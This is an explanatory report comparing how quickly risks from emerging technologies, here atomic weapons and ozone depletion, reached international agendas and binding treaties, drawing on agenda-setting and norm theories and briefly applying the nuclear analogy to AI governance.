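# How fast emerging technology risks reach international agendas

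## What it means for a risk to reach the international agenda

International agenda-setting is the process by which governments come to treat a problem as something they should discuss together. Diplomats have limited meeting days and ministers can follow only so many subjects, so most problems never reach the agenda. Risks from new technology are harder still to raise because someone has to warn of a harm that may not have happened yet, in a field few officials understand, while companies and armed forces are already investing in it.

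Governments have taken up emerging technology risks at very different speeds. The United Nations General Assembly addressed atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima. Governments set up a joint body on climate change only in 1988, although a Swedish chemist had worked out the basic effect in 1896. Comparing nine episodes between 1945 and 2026, from atomic weapons to general-purpose AI, can help test four suspected causes of speed: sudden shocks, agreement among experts, campaigning networks and the interests of the strongest states. The comparison depends on what counts as reaching the international agenda and on the date from which the delay is measured.

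### From a mention to a treaty

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, an influential 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, separates the governmental agenda (the subjects that officials take seriously at a given time) from the decision agenda (the shorter list on which they are about to decide). International politics needs a finer division because there is no world government to make decisions and states take on most obligations only by consent.

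The weakest form of attention is a mention in a speech, such as a foreign minister's warning to the General Assembly, which may lead to nothing. The first mention of a risk is also nearly impossible to date, since someone has usually said something similar before. A risk gets stronger attention when it becomes an item of business for an intergovernmental body, meaning an organisation or conference whose members are states. The body may pass a resolution on the risk, ask a group of experts to study it, or call a meeting on that subject alone. Governments then have to send somebody and work out a position. A decision to negotiate goes further because it commits governments to drafting a text, which may be a political declaration without legal force or a treaty that binds the states that join it.

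The dates and intervals that matter for the comparison follow from these steps.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Warning date | The first public and specific warning of the risk by people qualified to give it |
| Agenda entry | The first time an intergovernmental body takes up the risk as an item of its own, by a resolution, a mandate or a dedicated meeting |
| Negotiating mandate | A decision by governments to start drafting an international text on the risk |
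| First binding global instrument | The first treaty or protocol on the risk that has legal force and is open to all states |
| Agenda lag | Time from warning date to agenda entry |
| Treaty lag | Time from agenda entry to the first binding global instrument |
| Negotiation time | Time from the start of formal negotiations to an agreed text |

The treaty lag ends when states adopt a treaty or open it for signature, not when it enters into force, because entry into force also depends on how quickly national parliaments ratify. Regional treaties, however strict, and declarations do not end the lag. Where no treaty exists yet, the lag so far is only a minimum, which matters when using the lags to make forecasts.

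### Where the clock starts

Climate change can reasonably be said to have entered the international agenda in 1988, but its agenda lag could be almost any length, depending on the first of those dates. In 1988 two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments joint assessments of the science. That December, the General Assembly endorsed the panel in a resolution on protecting the climate.

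Climate change reached the international agenda in 1988, which can look like nearly a century of neglect or a fairly quick response, depending on which scientific finding starts the count. The lag is 92 years from 1896, when the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. It is 31 years from 1957, when the American oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess argued that the oceans would absorb the gas more slowly than most scientists had assumed, so that it could build up in the air. It is 9 years from 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put the warming from a doubling at about three degrees, give or take one and a half.

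Measuring the lag from either the earliest precursor or the last warning before action biases the result. People who look for the origins of a famous issue tend to find ever earlier precursors, which lengthens the measured lag for famous issues in particular. Starting from the last big report before governments acted makes the lag look too short, because that report was chosen because action followed it.

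The timing for all nine episodes therefore starts from the first warning that passes four tests. It must be public, so a secret memorandum does not count. It must be specific, naming the technology, the harm and roughly how one leads to the other. It must come from people with relevant expertise. Finally, it must have been given as a warning, so a finding that someone only later recognised as alarming does not count. Where two warnings could reasonably qualify, the timing starts from the earlier one and the report mentions the later one.

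Arrhenius fails the last test because he wanted to explain the ice ages and later wrote of a warmer climate as something to look forward to. Revelle and Suess are a closer call, but they described the burning of fossil fuels mainly as a large geophysical experiment that science could learn from. The earliest good candidate is probably a 1965 report that the usual list of three omits. In it, a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, chaired by Revelle, publicly stated that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might change the climate in ways harmful to people, including by melting ice caps and raising sea levels. Counting from that report gives an agenda lag of 23 years.

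The end date is also debatable. The World Meteorological Organization held a World Climate Conference in 1979, but it covered climate in general, including natural variation. A 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, focused on greenhouse gases, but the scientists attended as individuals, not as government representatives. Accepting either date would shorten the lag by at most nine years, whereas moving the start from 1979 back to 1896 would lengthen it by 83.

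### What might set the pace

Kingdon developed his explanation of agendas from interviews with people working on health and transport policy in the United States. He started from a 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet partly by chance. The Brookings review *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) presents his framework as a direct descendant of that model, with three simultaneous streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists devise and debate proposals, often for years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. Kingdon called the occasional moments when the streams can be joined policy windows. During these windows, policy entrepreneurs,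 who already have a preferred solution, try to attach it to a current problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the windows as often brief.

If Kingdon is right, long periods of little movement followed by abrupt change are normal, and the length of the wait depends on whichever stream arrives last. A risk with a workable remedy should reach the agenda faster than one that experts can only diagnose. His account fits diplomacy imperfectly, though, because the politics stream he studied came from one country. An international window has to open in many capitals at about the same time, which ought to make it rarer.

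A focusing event often opens a window. Kingdon used the term for disasters and crises, but also for symbols that suddenly catch on and for policymakers' personal experiences. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Thomas Birkland argued for limiting it to disasters and crises. His 1997 book defined focusing events as rare, harmful events that affect a particular community and become known to officials and the public at the same time. He measured how much the agenda grew in the two years after such events. This implies that a shock should produce agenda entry within months or a couple of years. One of his examples is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when television showed oil-covered animals against the Alaskan wilderness. He wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could send such pictures live.

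Birkland argues that an event may break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but that there is "no guarantee that the event will yield any policy change". Groups that dislike the proposed remedy can delay until alarm gives way to an argument about costs. He also concedes that his theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell how focal an event is until its effects appear. If researchers label events "focusing" because action followed, they will always find that focusing events lead to action. A fairer method is to choose events by their suddenness and visibility and then look at what followed, even if nothing did. Emerging technologies add a difficulty, since often no accident has happened by the warning date. For the comparison of cases, a focusing event therefore means a sudden visible harm or another kind of shock, such as a startling demonstration of what a technology can do.

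Expert agreement can put a risk on the international agenda without a disaster. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme for dealing with the problem. Officials facing a technical problem, such as a possible threat to the ozone layer, may not know what their own country's interest is. They ask the experts, whose interpretation then shapes what governments want. If members of the network go on to take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the first consultation. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink cite Haas's research on the cleanup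 of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

Haas offers no timings, but his argument implies that a risk should move quickly when specialists in several countries agree on both cause and remedy and officials listen to them, and slowly when the specialists are split. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same issue, suggested that experts could reach agreement only on matters somewhat removed from political struggle. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert advice. The evidence for the theory is limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A single case in which experts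 agreed and governments acted cannot show that the agreement made governments act sooner.

Advocacy networks are united more by a shared cause than by shared expertise. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes them as campaign groups, foundations, journalists and sympathetic officials who trade information across borders. Its best-known idea is the "boomerang", in which a group that cannot persuade its own government sends information to allies abroad, who get their governments or an international organisation to apply pressure from outside. The best-connected groups act as gatekeepers, and they matter a good deal in the case of landmines.

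Keck and Sikkink also argued that campaigns spread most easily across borders when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they concern equal legal opportunity. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) used this claim to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally while the temperance movement, with many of the same organisers, did not. A network can also improve its chances by choosing its words. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little headway under that name, and gained support when they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women. On this reasoning, a weapon that maims farmers should reach an agenda sooner than a technology whose victims are statistical or not yet born, which puts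 many emerging risks at a disadvantage.

Finnemore and Sikkink propose a life cycle for norms, or shared standards of appropriate behaviour. At first, committed individuals and organisations try to persuade governments one at a time. Once enough states have adopted the norm, a cascade begins, and other governments join largely for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states they are, since some norms mean little without the countries whose conduct is at issue. Their main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted in the 82 years between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more adopted in the next twenty years.

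A forecaster using this cycle would expect support for a norm to grow slowly and then steeply, and would be wary of projecting the early pace forward. Norms usually reach the agenda during the slow part. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that most norms must be built into international rules or organisations before they can tip, although women's suffrage tipped without this. They also suggest that the whole cycle is speeding up, because there are more international organisations and better communications. The norm against violence against women went from first campaigns to cascade in under twenty years. They call the speeding up a hypothesis and say that the information is inadequate, and their evidence is a comparison of two norms that both succeeded. They also have no theory of why norms tip, so the cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to use in advance.

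The remaining factor is great-power interest, meaning whether the strongest states gain or lose when others discuss or regulate a risk. The United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), yet both norms spread fast, which fits badly with the usual expectation that great-power support speeds things up and opposition slows them down. Margarita Petrova goes further, arguing that a norm can take off because of great-power opposition when campaigners and a group of leading states actively push for change. One possible mechanism is procedural. Many arms-control forums work by consensus, so any one state can block a decision, but a great power that stays out of a separate negotiation cannot block it.

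### Getting on the agenda and getting a rule

Counting from 1965, climate change took 23 years to become its own agenda item. The General Assembly gave a negotiating mandate in December 1990, talks began in February 1991, and governments adopted the Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, after about fifteen months of negotiation. The treaty lag was under four years, partly because the convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions. Governments had to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to set such limits. The date of a first binding instrument therefore doesn't measure how strong the instrument is.

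Brookings asks separately why some problems get onto agendas and why some policies that get there are never adopted. The distinction matters for international risks because getting an item discussed is much easier than getting states to accept rules. Putting an item before the General Assembly takes a simple majority at most, and a government that dislikes the subject loses little by letting others talk. A treaty requires each state to accept limits on itself, and sometimes to pay for new equipment or give up a weapon. So a government can consistently welcome discussion and resist rules. It can even use discussion to delay rules, since officials can point to a study group when campaigners ask what is being done.

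The suspected causes may therefore affect different lags. Shocks, experts and campaigns work largely by drawing attention, so their effect should show up in the agenda lag. Great-power interest and the cost of a remedy should matter more once states have to bind themselves. If that is correct, a short agenda lag is little help in predicting how long a treaty will take. But the effects probably overlap somewhat. A campaign that continues through the negotiations can change what a government is willing to sign, and a great power can sometimes keep an item off the programme of a forum it dominates, in which case the item's supporters may take it to another forum.

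## Atomic weapons, 1945–1968

Atomic weapons reached the international agenda faster than any of the other eight risks. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 24 January 1946, 171 days later, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission to deal with the problem. The first worldwide limit on what states could do with the weapons, the partial test ban treaty of 1963, came more than seventeen years after that, and the few governments responsible for the delay were the same ones that had put the weapons on the agenda so quickly.

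### Warnings that stayed secret

Physicists had seen the danger well before Hiroshima. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the Anglo-American bomb project, expected an arms race after the war and thought early talks with the Soviet Union might prevent it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he put this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August, and left the second meeting believing he had made an impression. In September the two leaders signed a note that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

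In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the *Franck Report* (1945) to the US Secretary of War. The committee argued that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union did so in four years. The committee suggested exploding a bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined.

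Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the report was classified SECRET and probably first circulated widely in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored version. By then the UN commission had existed for almost four months. Neither warning could have put the subject before an international body, because the few people who read them were bound to secrecy. Newspapers had speculated about uranium explosives in 1939, but physicists then disagreed about whether such a bomb was possible. The time from public knowledge to international agenda is therefore counted from 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bomb and spoke of protecting the world from sudden destruction.

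### The first resolution

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took the idea to Moscow in December. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side placed atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised Byrnes by agreeing, on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The United States could usually count on a majority in the General Assembly, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

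On 6 January 1946 Britain submitted the draft resolution to create an atomic energy commission on behalf of itself, the Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and Canada, so every state with a veto was a sponsor. The UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946) shows that some delegations wanted a more representative commission. Even so, 47 of the 51 members voted for the resolution and none voted against it. The commission was to make proposals for sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals and protecting states that complied from those that cheated.

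The commission's mandate was enormous, but it committed the sponsors to little. The American delegate had assured the General Assembly's First Committee that the commission could recommend measures but could not compel any state to adopt them, and the committee approved the sponsors' text without change.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The group's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

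A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one still has to guess what its owner intends. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, which is much easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful plant, according to a passage quoted in Rydell's *Going for Baruch*. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain no lasting advantage. The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and materials in stages, and its bombs last.

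Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress respected, to present the American position. On 14 June 1946 Baruch offered the commission a tougher version of the plan. He wanted certain punishment for violators that no veto could block, and a survey of Soviet uranium as one of the first steps. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process after giving up little.

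Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In his retrospective *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, describes this as unilateral American disarmament with no means of checking on other states.

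The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The United States was bringing its army home from Europe and relied on a handful of bombs to offset Soviet divisions, so it would not give them up before inspecting the Soviet Union. The Soviet government relied on the secrecy of its factory locations for protection against an American atomic attack, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed them, so it would not admit inspectors until the bombs were gone.

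Baruch then made ending the veto over punishments a condition of any agreement. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that the veto hardly mattered, because the only real remedy against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, which needed no vote. But Baruch had promoted the point so heavily to the American public that he could not easily back down. On 30 December 1946 he forced a vote in the commission, and ten members supported the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. A press report of the time, collected in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, named the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. Its readers would have had little idea that the American and Soviet governments disagreed about almost everything that affected their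 security.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission held more than 200 meetings before it reported an impasse in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

### Whether the failure was avoidable

Goldschmidt, who had helped to write the rejection, makes the best case that a chance was missed. In June 1947 Gromyko offered something new, an international commission whose inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants and could investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the odds of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The majority turned the offer down in April 1948, partly because periodic visits would not uncover hidden plants. Yet by 1986, Goldschmidt notes, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had accepted much the same inspection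 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not even cover uranium mines. He doesn't think that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but he argues that if talks on inspection had been far enough along, they might have led to a treaty that left two nuclear powers with small arsenals.

Oppenheimer also thought the Americans shared some of the blame. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, he criticized Washington for relying on UN forums that had no real diplomatic power instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly.

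Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure to agree on international control was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their view, better policymaking would not have prevented it, and only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in late 1945 or a rough equality of power between the two sides. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Many American officials thought the Soviet Union was many years from having one and saw no urgent need to bargain.

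Soviet records count against Goldschmidt's reading of the 1947 offer. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams from November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international control to the Soviet position because the Americans were attacking its absence. That looks more like a debating move than a change of policy. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Agreement on abolition was therefore very unlikely. A limited deal to cap arsenals or stop their spread is harder to rule out, because both governments' plans in those years aimed at abolition and a cap was never seriously considered.

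### Fallout and the test ban

Governments turned to partial measures in the 1950s. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted safeguards on the plants they ran. The Acheson–Lilienthal group had thought safeguards on nationally run plants inadequate. Eisenhower's offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

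A test accident then gave the public a more immediate reason for alarm. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets.

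Within five weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. More than thirty million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and in 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN an appeal from over nine thousand scientists. Testing was a much easier issue to campaign on than international ownership of uranium had been, because the victims were identifiable, the link between a test and an illness was easy to understand, and the remedy was simply to stop testing.

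American, British and Soviet negotiators began formal talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three countries suspended testing. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which scientists could not always distinguish from earthquakes on seismographs. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government suspected espionage, much as it had in 1946. It resumed testing in September 1961. By early 1963 the Soviet government would accept two or three inspections a year, and the American government wanted at least seven.

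In Moscow in July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could detect violations from its own territory. They left underground tests out of the ban, so weapons development could continue. The treaty dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public but did little to limit the arms race. France and China refused to join.

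### Cuba, the hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, helped make that compromise possible. It also led to the hotline, a permanent teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, some messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken many hours to transmit and translate. On 20 June 1963, less than eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up the link. American negotiators had suggested better communications in spring 1962, so a proposal already existed when the crisis came, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. The hotline involved only two states and limited no weapons. It is now often cited as a precedent for a US–China channel for AI incidents.

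Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons in the General Assembly in 1958, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously called for an agreement. Little happened until the superpowers decided that an agreement was in their interest. China's first test, in October 1964, showed that the bomb would not remain with rich industrial countries. The United States and the Soviet Union then had to settle a dispute over a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany access to the weapons. Once the Americans dropped the fleet, the two sides could agree on a text and submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

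The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection in return for access to peaceful technology. The treaty therefore required much more of other countries than of the superpowers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons.

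### What great-power interest explains

Great-power interest clearly helped to bring atomic weapons onto the agenda in 1946, but we can't conclude from this case that it was the decisive cause, because the other suspected causes pushed in the same direction. Hiroshima was an extremely strong focusing event, and atomic scientists were organising and lobbying for international control by the end of 1945.

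After Castle Bravo, the campaign for a test ban had a visible disaster, support from scientists and a mass following. It still took more than nine years to get a treaty, which covered only what the nuclear powers could accept with little sacrifice. This fits the claim that great-power interests affect how long a treaty takes more than how long an issue takes to reach the agenda. The claim is less useful for prediction because those interests changed. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in 1946 but was helping to impose them on other states by 1968. An observer in 1946 would also have misread Soviet interests, because Stalin's weapons programme was secret and the public dispute was about the veto.

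### The nuclear analogy for AI

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from this history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and found that the useful ones seldom depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence, others look for mistakes to avoid, and others cite the Acheson–Lilienthal report as evidence that governments can seriously consider radical proposals.

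The analogy is less useful as a template for governing AI. Many authors propose an "IAEA for AI", but according to most of the analyses Hatz reviewed, inspectors would struggle to monitor software that spreads and changes quickly. Some propose controlling advanced chips instead, as the Acheson–Lilienthal group proposed controlling uranium. That group assumed that good uranium ore was scarce, but Summerscales notes that prospectors had found far more of it by the 1950s. Chip controls would likewise depend on advanced chips remaining scarce.

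The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even for humanity's good. Sovereignty did matter, but so did the United States having the bomb when the Soviet Union did not. AI rivals of similar strength would face a different bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying mainly on this outcome as evidence, since it is a single case that one large shock might have changed.

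The months just after Hiroshima are the weakest comparison for judging how quickly AI risks will reach international agendas. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" By then, the world had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Anyone who expects AI rules to follow the 1946 timetable is assuming a similar shock, while anyone who expects a twenty-year wait is assuming a rivalry like the early Cold War.

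### Dates and lags

The treaty lag runs to the test ban of 1963 because earlier treaties did less to limit weapons. The IAEA's founding statute of 1956 was a binding treaty open to all states, but it obliged none of them to limit their own weapons, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions on only one continent. The Security Council asked the first commission for a draft treaty in March 1947, but the mandates below are the later ones that produced results. If fallout is counted as a separate risk starting with Castle Bravo, its agenda lag was at most 21 months, because the General Assembly set up a scientific committee on radiation in December 1955. The test ban followed seven years and eight months later.

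| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 6 August 1945 | 6 August 1945 |
| Agenda entry | 24 January 1946 | 24 January 1946 |
| Negotiating mandate | August 1958, by agreement of the three nuclear powers | November 1965, by General Assembly resolution |
| Binding global instrument | 5 August 1963 | 1 July 1968 |
| Agenda lag | 171 days | 171 days |
| Treaty lag | 17 years 6 months | 22 years 5 months |
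| Negotiation time | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 10 months, from the first US draft in August 1965 |

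## Ozone depletion, 1974–1987

Ozone depletion reached the UN on the basis of a calculation, whereas atomic weapons had reached it after the United States destroyed two cities. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Governments met to discuss the problem less than three years later, then took another ten and a half years to agree on limits. They had already decided to negotiate when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which many accounts credit for the agreement, and the hole's cause was still unproven when they signed.

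### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing, which made them useful. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecules and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Because CFCs rise slowly, the damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell.

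Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had already suggested that nitrous oxide from fertilisers might threaten the ozone layer, and other scientists had raised the same concern about the exhaust of supersonic aircraft. Molina and Rowland were the first to make the case against CFCs, so the agenda lag starts with their paper of 28 June 1974. In it, they cautiously asked for better estimates of the levels at which environmental problems might begin. That September, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, they called for a ban.

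### Spray cans first

Consumers and companies acted before most governments did. In 1975 the household-products firm Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and the U.S. government banned all but essential ones in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

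The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. A company spokesman estimated that CFC-related industry was worth more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. But DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and its critics held it to that promise for the next thirteen years.

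In March 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought representatives of 33 countries and the European Commission to Washington, where they adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The plan divided research and monitoring among national and international agencies but contained no controls. UNEP's Governing Council had asked for the meeting in 1976, but the agenda lag ends at the meeting, just as the lag for climate change ends at the creation of the IPCC and not at the decisions that led to it.

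Progress then slowed for two reasons. The aerosol bans had dealt with the use of CFCs that the public knew about, so interest faded. Forecasts of ozone loss also fell. After the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of 16 per cent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, but Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The new Reagan administration had little sympathy for the proposal anyway, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternative chemicals. Meanwhile, new uses in car air conditioning, foam and electronics pushed world production back above its pre-ban level.

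### From Vienna to Montreal

UNEP's Governing Council decided in May 1981 that governments should draft a convention. Formal drafting began in January 1982, when a working group of legal and technical experts first met in Stockholm. At the time, the scientific case seemed to be getting weaker.

In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed an annex that would limit CFC use. The United States and Canada came to support a worldwide ban on non-essential aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each measure would have cost its supporters very little. The United States and Canada already had the ban at home, and the Community had already adopted a cap under which its factories had enough idle capacity to go on increasing output for years.

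The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, contained no controls. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, it dealt with research, cooperation and monitoring, which disappointed many people. But the Vienna conference passed a resolution asking UNEP to start negotiating a CFC protocol and to hold a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible.

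Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986. Nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), dozens of countries met in Montreal to sign it. The American delegation had first asked for a freeze followed by a near-total phase-out, while the European Community had offered a freeze and perhaps a cut of 20 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, industrial countries would freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent by mid-1994 and halve it by mid-1999. They would also freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years before starting.

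### What the ozone hole did

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Scientists had expected a slight thinning over many decades. The ozone hole had no identifiable victims, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it was a shock in the wider sense of a startling finding that reached officials and the public at the same time.

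Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained in his 1991 history *Ozone Diplomacy* that the Antarctic ozone hole played no part in the negotiations. He wrote that the delegates deliberately did not discuss the Antarctic, because nobody knew what was causing the loss, and worked from computer models of the global ozone layer. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected natural changes in air circulation or solar activity, so opponents could easily have attacked a case that rested on the hole.

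The dates support Benedick on several points. The hole cannot have put ozone on the international agenda, because UNEP had done that eight years before the paper reporting it appeared. The Vienna conference had also decided to negotiate a protocol, and set 1987 as the target year, before the paper came out. The evidence that chlorine was responsible came too late to influence the negotiations. Scientists announced shortly after the signing in Montreal that research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide inside the hole, and Benedick later dated the "smoking gun" to March 1988.

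Newspapers covered the ozone hole even though it was left out of the meetings. By the spring of 1986 American environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". The head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said that society could no longer afford to experiment with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a "political trigger", partly because the word "hole" was more frightening than a declining trend. They write that industry representatives took the new mood as a sign that strict American regulation was coming.

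Alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole probably made the cuts deeper. In March 1985 governments could not agree even on a freeze, but thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC consumption. The hole's effect is impossible to isolate, however, because CFC production was growing again and DuPont changed its position in the same period. On timing alone, Benedick has the stronger argument.

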